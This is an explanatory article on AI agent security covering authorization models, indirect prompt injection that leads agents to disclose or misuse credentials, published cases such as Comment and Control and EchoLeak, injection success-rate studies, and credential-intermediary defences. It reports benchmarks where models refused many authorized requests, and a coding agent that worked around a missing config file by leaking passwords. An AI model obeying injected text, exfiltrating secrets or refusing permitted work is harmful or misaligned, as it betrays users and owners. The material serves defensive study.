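The rule is stricter than Hardy's solution. Tymshare's users presumably had no right to edit the statistics file, so limiting the compiler to the permissions it shared with them would have stopped it from keeping statistics. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has the same problem. It defines a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a resource that it has permission to access but its user does not. Read literally, this definition includes the compiler even when it is harmlessly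 recording statistics.

An agent also has housekeeping tasks, such as recording which tickets it has handled. These should run on the agent's own authority, and the harness, not the model, should determine which requests count as housekeeping. Otherwise the model, like the compiler, has two sources of authority and nothing to keep them separate.

### Leaving the check to the model

Many agent frameworks make no such check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes between giving an agent a refund tool and deciding whether a particular refund, for a given amount and customer, is allowed. A framework that only provides the tool leaves that decision to the model. Models are poorly suited to make it because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever is prompting them.

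*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audited four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None of them gave the model a list of what the sender may do, and the audit found no check in any of them that compared a tool call with the user's permissions. This is deliberate in OpenClaw, the best known of the four, because its security policy covers a personal assistant with one trusted operator. In that setting *U* and *A* belong to the same person, and a gap between them appears only when a team starts to share the assistant.

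In April 2026, the team then tested how well ten leading models decide for themselves whether to act. In 45 pairs of scenarios, a verified user asked for the same action twice, once with permission and once without. A model passed a pair only if it acted in one case and declined in the other. Without any information about permissions, the models passed 4.9% of pairs by luck, since the two requests looked identical. When the prompt listed the user's permissions, they passed 51.8%.

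So the average model got about half the pairs right even when it was given the answer. Across all the benchmark's scenarios, including some with instructions inside documents, models with full information refused 86% of unauthorized requests but completed only about 63% of authorized ones. Some refused because the data looked sensitive, although the user was entitled to it. A five-turn limit accounts for some of the other failures. Grok 4.20 erred the opposite way, completing 79% of authorized requests and refusing only 32% of unauthorized ones.

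Newer models may do better, but there is little reason to depend on them for this. Ordinary software can check a list to see whether Sam may read a table before the call goes out. Siu and colleagues calculated that a perfect check of this kind would eliminate the unauthorized actions but not the unnecessary refusals, because software can't make a call that the model has declined to make.

### When the agent's own access is too broad

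Checks on users help less when an attacker reaches the agent another way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* illustrates this with an invented scenario. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published it in May 2026. In the scenario, an organization lets an agent handle procurement approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments.

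No alert goes off, and the audit logs "appear legitimate". Each entry correctly records a trusted agent doing routine work, so an investigator has no obvious reason to look further. Narrowing *A* would have helped more here than checking *U*, because an agent that could prepare payments but not approve them would have let the attacker do much less.

Another scenario in the guidance is closer to Hardy's. An agent that installs security patches has write access to files across the company's devices. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. Checking the request against the insider's own permissions would have stopped the deletion. The agencies recommend checking authorization on every request, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision left over from startup. They also advise organizations to use agents only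 for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the procurement agent.

Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running agents, had the same weakness. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described excessive default permissions on the platform. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for this kind of risk. The team built a malicious agent and deployed it in a controlled environment, and reported no case of anyone using the weakness against a customer.

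By default, an agent on the platform ran with a *service agent*, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can access a customer's resources. The team's agent extracted that account's credentials, which let the team read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. The team could also download Google's private software images, list others they hadn't known about, and read deployment files in the separate project that Google runs for each agent.

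The credentials did not open a restricted Google bucket named in the deployment files. The agent's token also had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, which the customer could not edit. These scopes were far too broad, but reading anyone's mail would also have required a separate permission, which the account doesn't have by default. Access to mail followed an intersection rule, since it required both the scope and the independent permission.

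After Unit 42 reported its findings, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses. It recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that the service agent can't alter the images that other customers' agents depend on. Google has since changed the deployment process, so the original code may no longer work, but Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default permissions. A customer who followed all the usual advice about inherited credentials could still have had this problem, because the agent used its own account, with permissions nobody at the customer's company had chosen, rather than a person's credential.

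### Six people in one channel

Suppose the company adds Dana's agent to a chat channel with six members. An accountant, who is allowed to read payroll data, asks for last month's overtime bill. All the checks pass, and the agent posts the figures where the other five members, who aren't allowed to read payroll data, can see them. Limiting the agent to the permissions that all six members share would prevent this, but then a single trainee joining the channel could make the agent nearly useless. It is better for the agent to reply to the accountant privately.

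Even then, the payroll figures may remain in the text that the model reads. If Sam later asks a related question, the model can repeat the figures without querying the database, so the database can't block the answer. The agent needs a separate context for each person as well as separate permissions.

Formal versions of the intersection rule can miss this. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) computes an agent's access as the overlap of three conditions: an authorized user has delegated to the agent, the agent is in an active session in the right part of the organization, and the resource is within the scope of the delegation. The system checks these conditions at each request. If Bob delegates access to a folder for one hour, the overlap is empty when the hour ends, and the agent loses access without anyone revoking a token.

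As published, though, the central check seems to pass if any authorized user has delegated to the agent, even if someone else is asking. If Dana and Sam both delegate to one agent and only Dana is authorized, her delegation could satisfy the check while the agent answers Sam. Giving each user's conversation its own agent identity would close that gap but would create many more identities to manage.

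### Harmless pieces, sensitive whole

An intersection also allows or denies access to each resource separately, but some information is sensitive only when combined. Sam is allowed to read customers' addresses and support tickets, in which customers sometimes mention when they will be away. An agent with both permissions could produce a list of empty houses. Sam could do that by hand, but it would take him days, and he would probably realize what the list revealed.

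*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) formalizes the question of whether a user who may access each of several pieces of data is also entitled to a result that combines them, and describes it as unsolved in the general case. It cites an attack that succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios by splitting a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate security policy. Dividing the data between agents does not fully solve the problem, because someone can question each agent in turn and combine the answers. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies that situation, using records such as one customer's purchase of a blood pressure monitor, which reveal little until someone links them to other facts.

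### Working out what the task needs

*T* had three permissions in the invoice example because Dana already knew where the fault was. Sam doesn't know, and neither does the agent when it starts. The fault might be in a tax library in another repository, so *T* can change halfway through the job.

The permissions an agent needs also depend on its plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that a system can give a plan exactly the permissions it needs and still give too many, if a different plan would have done the job with fewer. They propose looking first for an adequate plan that fits within the permissions the agent already has, and asking for more only if there isn't one.

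However, there may be no smallest *T*. Suppose one plan reads the customer's bank details and another sends the order history to an outside tax service. Neither set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem and notes that MiniScope, a system that selects OAuth scopes for an agent's plan, settles such choices by assigning a penalty to each permission. Whoever sets the penalties therefore decides which exposure the company would rather accept.

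Recent proposals differ mainly in when they fix *T*. An early decision is hard for an attacker to influence, but it rests on little information. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts which permissions a task will need before the agent has seen any repository text or tool output, then limits the agent to those permissions for the whole task. Instructions hidden in the code therefore can't expand the agent's permissions. But it is hard to predict the right permissions without seeing the code when the task is to find a bug.

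*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how often such predictions are wrong. The system grants a permission only if it is within the department's ceiling, a classifier predicts from the task description that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination. Noyan trained a small language model as the classifier on 500 tasks from an invented company, with 15 possible permissions, and tested it on 100 more. It granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of the test tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission in 21%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, the figures were 42% and 11% respectively.

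The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4%, although the figure also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a permission they needed, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting. The design also relies on an honest task description, and the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker has tampered with that description.

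*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes replacing OAuth scopes with PAuth, a system that authorizes individual operations. A scope can permit transfers but can't specify "$100 to Bob". Under PAuth, each service reads the user's task and works out for itself which calls to expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, and Citi reports that balance as $400 in a signed message, Chase will accept a payment of $100 to Citi and refuse one of $101. The agent can't forge the balance because it can't produce Citi's signature.

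In tests on 100 fully specified tasks, PAuth allowed every legitimate step and blocked all 634 improper calls. When the tasks were given in their original, looser wording, 29 needed an extra confirmation from the user. Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous, that each service's language model translates it correctly, and that the user reviews it carefully before submitting it. These assumptions are reasonable for a bank transfer, but a request such as "Find out why this invoice is wrong and fix it" doesn't specify any operation that a repository could check in advance.

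*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting *T* change as the work goes on. In its example, an ordinary GitHub token gives a coding assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. Under the proposal, the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and gains more for short periods, within limits set by its owner. Each temporary permission uses part of a budget, with editing using more than reading, and the agent sees the amount before it chooses.

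The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties. One rule bars a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change things or send them outside. If a session already has a fraction φ of the forbidden properties, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 if it has one of the three and 3 if it has two. The system refuses any permission that would add the third. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, because the model may still have the data in its context.

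Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea, and it depends on owners setting sensible limits and prices. The idea would also stop Sam's request partway. Once the agent has read a customer's ticket and the order, it has untrusted input and sensitive data in the same session, so it can't edit the invoicing code. Dana would have to start a new session for the repair, with a description of the bug that leaves out the ticket's text and the customer's details.

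## How text an agent reads can lead it to expose credentials

When Dana's agent opens a customer's ticket, its next step depends partly on text written by a stranger. Most tickets contain only complaints, but any of them could carry an indirect prompt injection. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute such attacks to an external adversary, who can't interact with the agent directly but can change what it reads. They consider this the most constrained kind of attacker, and a highly realistic one.

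### Four conditions for a leak

An injection exposes a credential only if four conditions hold together:

1. *Outside text.* The agent reads material that an outsider can write, such as a ticket, a web page or a comment on public code.
2. *A mistaken instruction.* The model treats part of that material as something it should do.
3. *A reachable secret.* The agent can read a credential, for instance in a settings file or an environment variable.
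4. *A way out.* The agent can put text somewhere the attacker will see it.

Dana's agent meets the first condition because it reads tickets and the fourth because it replies to customers. If it runs on her laptop with access to her files, it also meets the third, and only the model's judgement can then stop a hostile ticket from making it leak a key.

An agent can leak data through routes less obvious than a reply. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that weaknesses in Salesforce's platform for business agents exposed customer records. The data left through DNS, the system that looks up the internet address for a domain name. Removing an agent's email tool could still leave that route open.

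Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Willison doesn't list the model's mistake of obeying the malicious text as a separate ingredient, but expects the same kind of leak wherever the three occur together. That amounts to assuming that the model will make the mistake sooner or later.

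Developers largely decide those three when they design an agent. Kim and colleagues describe seven design choices that affect security, including how much outside data the agent reads, how sensitive its own data is, and whether it can act or only answer. An agent that reads a fixed set of company documents and can only write answers gives an outsider little opportunity to misuse it. Dana's agent reads whatever customers write, opens company databases and edits code. She could make it safer by restricting any of these, but she built it to read tickets and fix bugs.

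Agents can also leak secrets without any attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then collected all of the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords. As at PocketOS, the agent worked around an obstacle on its own, so a filter for hostile text would have found nothing to flag.

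### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The model receives Sam's message, a customer's ticket, and the markers that separate them as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In training, developers reward the model for following the text after some markers and for treating the text after others as information. The model therefore strongly tends to respect the markers, but it may not when the wording is unlike anything in its training.

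Sending a command and a customer's text separately protects a database because the database parses the command before it processes the text. In a language model, the same computation processes the customer's text and produces the next tool call, with no earlier step that interprets the command on its own.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the markers of a conversation are themselves a weak point. The researchers ran a public competition in which people attacked 13 leading models, then tried a sample of the successful attacks on other models. Of the three strategies that transferred best, two imitated the markers or messages of a genuine conversation. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from one company's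 training.

Even perfect markers would leave a problem, because some instructions in outside text are legitimate. A repository's contributor guide may list the tests to run before any change, and Dana wants her agent to run them. A customer may write, "Please send the corrected invoice to our new address," and the agent should probably take that seriously too. But a thief could write the same words. The difference lies in who wrote the ticket and what that person is entitled to ask, and the model often can't determine either from the text.

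An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would therefore be safe from injection but not much use to Sam. Developers instead train models to judge which instructions fit the user's request, and attackers look for instructions that seem to fit. In the competition, the harmful action was always related to the agent's task. For example, an agent checking for urgent email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, and its user would miss the deadline.

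### Disclosure and misuse

Aikido, a security company that studied coding agents, warns that an agent compromised by prompt injection may cause secrets to be "leaked or misused". Leaks and misuse call for different responses.

In a disclosure, the agent reveals the credential itself. Suppose a hostile ticket leads Dana's agent to a settings file, and the agent copies a repository key from it into a reply. If the key works for anyone who holds it, the attacker can use it from any computer until it expires or Dana replaces it. The attacker can also do everything the key permits. If the key can delete repositories, the attacker can delete them, even if Dana's harness gives the model only two repository tools, one to read a file and one to edit it.

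A disclosed key leaves traces. Scanning software may recognize its format in a place where it shouldn't be, and the repository's log may show requests from an unfamiliar address. Once Dana knows the key was disclosed, she can revoke it so that the thief's copy stops working.

In a misuse, the agent carries out the attacker's request with a credential that it never reveals. If Dana keeps the key inside the harness, the agent can't repeat it to anyone, but it can still call the tools. If text in a ticket leads the agent to edit the invoicing code, the harness attaches the key just as it would for a request from Sam.

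Scanning for stolen secrets afterwards won't reveal the misuse, because nobody stole one. The request came from the usual machine, under the usual account, for an action within the key's scope. Replacing the key doesn't help either, because the harness receives the new key and the next hostile ticket can lead the agent to misuse it too. To detect the misuse, somebody has to compare what the agent did with what Sam asked it to do.

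Misuse also requires less than disclosure does. The agent only has to be able to use the credential, not read it. If the attacker wants to damage something rather than learn something, the agent doesn't need a way to send text out. Unlike someone who has copied the credential, though, the attacker can act only when the agent reads the hostile text, and only through the agent's tools.

Sam may not notice anything in either case. In most of the competition's scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants managed this 8,648 times. Most agent programs keep a history of tool calls that the user can open, but the team points out that these histories are too long and complex for people to check effectively.

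### Coding agents in build pipelines

A build pipeline is a series of automated steps that runs when somebody changes code, proposes a change or reports a problem. Many companies use GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, and some have added coding agents that review proposed changes or sort problem reports, which GitHub calls issues. Pipelines often hold credentials for publishing software or changing live systems. Any GitHub user can usually open an issue on a public repository, so an agent may read text written by strangers while running in a pipeline that holds these credentials.

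Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that three such agents could expose their credentials in this way. They published the work in 2026 under the name "Comment and Control". VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists what each agent exposed:

| Agent | Credentials exposed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token |
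| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A Gemini API key |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | A GitHub token, Copilot-related tokens and others |

The disclosed credentials would not be equally useful to a thief. The GitHub token that a pipeline receives automatically stops working when the job ends or soon after, but a model provider's API key normally works until somebody replaces it, and until then the thief can run models at the owner's expense. The attackers needed no server of their own to receive the secrets, because each agent could publish them on GitHub as part of its normal work.

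When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a repository, GitHub by default gives the resulting pipeline run no secrets. This should have removed the third condition, but according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, most AI agent integrations need secrets to work, so they use a different trigger that supplies them. Repositories that kept the default are less exposed, although hostile text could still come from collaborators or comment fields.

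VibeCodeHQ gives the dates of the companies' responses. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid a bounty in November. Google resolved the Gemini problem over the same two months. GitHub dismissed the Copilot report in February 2026, then reopened it and paid a bounty in March.

None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Security teams use software that checks their systems against that catalogue, so they can easily miss a flaw without a number. In an interview that ThreatCluster reproduces from The Register, Guan said that some users are "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning their pipelines keep using an old copy of the agent. Those users "may never know they are vulnerable".

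Aikido demonstrated the same kind of weakness in a private test environment, without real tokens. It informed the affected companies, and Google fixed it in Gemini CLI.

The problem returned in June 2026 with Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub pipelines. Microsoft and a researcher who goes by RyotaK each reported a flaw. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, a single issue could start a chain that exposed credentials for live systems. To close the whole chain, users need both Claude Code 2.1.128 or later and version 1.0.94 or later of the action. These flaws had no CVE numbers either, so a team that relied on its scanner might have installed neither update.

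### One public agent and its neighbours

A disclosed credential can do more damage when agents share a cloud account. In October 2026, Zenity Labs, a security research team, described a set of flaws called AgentCorruption in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarizes the findings. A prompt injection led one publicly accessible agent to reveal its temporary cloud credentials. By default, the role behind those credentials could read, change and delete every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

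With that access, the researchers could read private conversations, download the agents' code, take credentials stored elsewhere and alter an agent's long-term memory. An attacker needs only a few minutes to plant a false memory, which can influence the agent long after a temporary credential has expired. This weakens the usual argument for temporary credentials, that a thief has little time to use them.

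Unit 42 had found similarly broad defaults on Google's platform in March, but its team had to deploy its own malicious agent. On Amazon's platform, an outsider needed only to reach an agent that the company had opened to the public. If Dana's company ran a public chatbot for opening hours in the same account as her support agent, an attacker could use the chatbot to steal the support agent's stored credentials, even if she had set that agent's permissions perfectly.

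### Leaks with no stolen key

The best-known misuse case involves the GitHub MCP server, which lets an agent work with a user's repositories. In 2025, Invariant Labs described a developer with public and private repositories who asks an agent to look at the open issues in a public one. An issue written by an attacker can lead the agent to read a private repository and publish its contents in the public one. GitHub receives requests that the developer is entitled to make, and the developer's credential is not leaked.

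According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers called the vulnerability an architectural problem rather than a bug in the server's code, and there was no obvious fix. The same was true of Hardy's compiler, where each part worked as written but combining them caused the problem. Developers can prevent the leak by checking each action before they approve it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow", which is understandable because an agent that keeps asking permission doesn't save much work.

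A year later, a newer GitHub product had a similar problem. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that on 6 July 2026 Noma Security disclosed a way to make GitHub's Agentic Workflows, then a technical preview, reveal the contents of private repositories. An outsider needed no stolen credentials or code, only to post an ordinary-looking public issue. An MCP server again released the data. The attack got past several layers of defence that GitHub had built into the product.

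EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that exposed company data. Copilot can search a user's work documents and messages, and it also reads material that outsiders send. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could combine these two abilities to extract data such as chat histories and documents without the user clicking anything. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence of malicious exploitation.

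In EchoLeak, Copilot already had the user's access to the documents, so an attacker who could direct it did not need a password. No credential left Microsoft's systems, and rotating every key afterward would have changed nothing. But a document can itself contain a credential, and GitGuardian's counts suggest that many do. When an agent can search ten years of files, a data leak can expose credentials even if the attacker did not plan it.

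*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for EchoLeak from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. EchoLeak has a CVE number although customers had nothing to install. The pipeline agents have none, although CVE numbers would have been more useful for them because users have to update those agents themselves.

These cases show that injection can expose or misuse credentials in products that many companies use. They are much weaker evidence of how often criminals do it, because in most of them researchers attacked their own test accounts and told the vendor. Public records probably also undercount misuse, since a victim whose key is still in place may never investigate.

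### How often injections succeed

Researchers now have much better measurements of the second condition, the model's mistake. In a January 2025 test by NIST, known attacks hijacked an agent 11% of the time and newly developed ones 81%. In the larger and more recent competition by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and about 3.2% succeeded.

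In each scenario, an agent received an ordinary task and one piece of outside text that the participant could write, such as an email or a code comment. The agent had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply concealed that action.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600. The success rate was 4.82% against agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, 3.13% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.51% against coding agents.

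The participants had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the preceding conversation, they knew exactly which action they had to cause, and they saw the agent's response before trying again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them more vulnerable. In the one direct comparison, which used attacks that had already worked somewhere, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

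The paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three companies whose models were in the competition. The organizers hid the models' names from participants so that no one could deliberately go easier on one company. But a few skilled attackers were responsible for a large share of the successful attacks, and small differences between models may mean little.

A model's capability, measured by its score on a hard science test, correlated only weakly with its resistance to injection, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Resistance depended more on which company had trained the model. If Dana is choosing a cheaper model for her agent, she can't tell from a good score on coding tasks how it will handle a hostile ticket.

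Models released in 2026 resist injection better, at least in their developers' published tests. Digital Applied (2026) cites figures for coding agents from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June. In tests with 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

The change was larger for browser agents. VentureBeat reported in May that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged. In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal and notes that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

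Zero failures in 129 is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. The scenarios are not a random sample, because attackers will look for cases the testers didn't think of. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, which also ran the public competition, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

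Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

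None of these tests measures credential theft on its own. An agent that resists 99.5% of attempts to make it approve a bad code change may do better or worse when the target is a key in a settings file. Results also depend heavily on the agent's environment, so a single number for a model can hide large differences. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

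### From one attempt to many

Even a low success rate per attempt can matter, because attackers can usually try again, for example where filing tickets is free. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, that chance is 39% after 100 attempts and 63% after 200.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates how often attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in another Gray Swan benchmark. The table compares the benchmark's measured results with two calculations. The first assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable. The second assumes that half the scenarios resist every attack and that attacks on the other half succeed 9.4% of the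 time, which gives the same average.

| Attempts | All scenarios equally vulnerable | Half the scenarios immune | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 31% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 63% |

The simple formula is close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred. The second calculation is crude but has roughly the right shape. Some scenarios seem to resist almost every attack, so extra attempts there add little, while in others a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. The competition showed the same pattern. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results had at least one success.

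This makes the average rate the wrong number for Dana to plan around, because it doesn't show whether her own agent, with its particular tools and tickets, resembles the scenarios where attacks failed or those where they succeeded. If her agent is vulnerable, a patient attacker will probably succeed. A model with a lower average mostly reduces the chance that her agent is vulnerable.

Safeguards around the model help, but repeated attempts can still get past them. When Opus 4.6 operated the graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

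An attacker can also reuse the same text, because a model's output varies and an attack that fails once can work later. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Throughout the competition, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

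An attacker can also test attacks on a different system first. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so somebody who finds a way past a strong model can expect to use it widely. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker could make the first two hundred attempts on a private copy of a similar agent, and Dana's company might then see only one hostile ticket.

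## Limiting what an agent can leak and what a leaked credential can do

A patient attacker may eventually write a ticket containing instructions that Dana's model follows, so her other defences have to work even then. She can keep credentials out of the agent's reach, make stolen ones less useful, restrict where data can go, or have a person approve the agent's actions. Some of these prevent disclosure but do almost nothing to stop misuse.

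### Keeping the secret away from the model

A credential intermediary stores a credential and makes requests with it on an agent's behalf. Dana's harness is a simple one, since it attaches a key that the model can't read. But the harness may run on the same computer and account as the agent's tools, and a tool that can open files may find the key. A separate intermediary keeps the secret out of the agent's reach, which removes one of the four conditions for a leak.

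Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe an intermediary for agents that connect to services such as Gmail and Slack. It works like this:

1. The user makes a request, and the agent writes a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers those calls. It asks the user to approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have.
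3. The agent receives a session token, which represents the approved scopes but doesn't work at Gmail or Slack.
4. MiniScope intercepts each call and checks it against the approved scopes. If the call passes, MiniScope attaches the user's real credential and forwards it.

Step 2 is difficult because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 available methods can be authorized in more than one way. MiniScope gives each scope a weight, by default the number of methods it permits, and selects the scopes with the lowest total weight that cover every planned call. An ordinary solver does this without a language model, so hostile text can influence the plan but not the calculation.

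In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. The user has so far approved only reading, so MiniScope asks for full access to the mailbox, including permission to delete. The user refuses, so the email is not deleted, but the task ends without a reply.

MiniScope counts as secure if every call that reaches a service falls within the permissions the user had granted by then. Zhu and colleagues say this definition doesn't cover attacks within those permissions, such as making the same call with different arguments. If the user has already allowed the agent to send mail, an attacker can still use hostile text to change the recipient, without getting the password or OAuth token.

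A thief might also steal the session token. The token would not work at Gmail, but anyone who could reach MiniScope with it could make the same calls as the agent until the session ended.

Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, set a stricter goal. They define *reusable authority* as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, whether with the secret itself or with anything derived from it that the service accepts. An agent should be able to cause an operation that its user has approved without ever holding such authority. In their Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, the intermediary is called a custodian. Suppose Dana's agent wants to save a one-line correction to the invoicing code:

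1. The agent makes its usual request to the repository, with a reference in place of the key. The reference identifies the key but gives no access to it.
2. The request becomes a complete description of the operation, *o*, which covers the action, the target, the exact change, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. The custodian adds a random value, *r*, that works only once.
3. Dana's phone displays the operation. If she approves it, her passkey (a sign-in key that stays on her device) signs β = H(*label* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)). H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, the label marks the signature's purpose, and ‖ joins the pieces together. The same use of the passkey also produces the key that unlocks the stored secret.
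4. The custodian recalculates β and checks the signature. It then unlocks the secret, makes the request and returns only the result to the agent.

If anyone alters the operation after Dana approves it, H(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. A thief who copies the custodian's storage gets only encrypted secrets. An attacker who takes over the custodian while it is carrying out a request can still read the secrets from its memory, unless the custodian runs on specially protected hardware.

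The protocol itself is fast. In a test on one machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The test used a simulated passkey and left out the time a person needs to decide, which would be far longer. Yu and colleagues leave open how much of a burden approvals would be in realistic work.

SUDP prevents more misuse than MiniScope because Dana approves a particular change, whereas a MiniScope user approves a scope. But the custodian will still carry out a harmful change if a hostile ticket leads the agent to propose it and Dana approves it, thinking it is a bug fix. She can also sign a *standing grant*, which permits repeated operations until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk work such as reading an inbox, where constant approval would be impractical. With such a grant, an agent influenced by an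 attacker could keep reading the inbox without asking her.

Both systems also protect only the credentials stored in them. If the agent uses an approved call to read a configuration file that contains a forgotten database password, the result includes the password.

### Ninety days or ten minutes

Some credentials will leak anyway, through old files, careless logging or a tool that nobody moved behind the intermediary. Restrictions on a credential reduce what a thief can do with it.

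Suppose Dana's agent uses a key valid for 90 days. If the key leaks on the first day and nobody notices, a thief can use it for up to 129,600 minutes. With a token valid for 10 minutes, the maximum exposure time is 12,960 times shorter.

This helps most when a long time passes between the leak and the theft. A ten-minute token would be useless to anyone who found it in an old commit, unlike the years-old secrets that GitGuardian found still working. But an attacker who arranged the leak may be ready to use the token at once, and a program can make many calls in ten minutes:

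| Caller | Calls in 10 minutes | Calls in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent making one call every 3 seconds | 200 | 2,592,000 |
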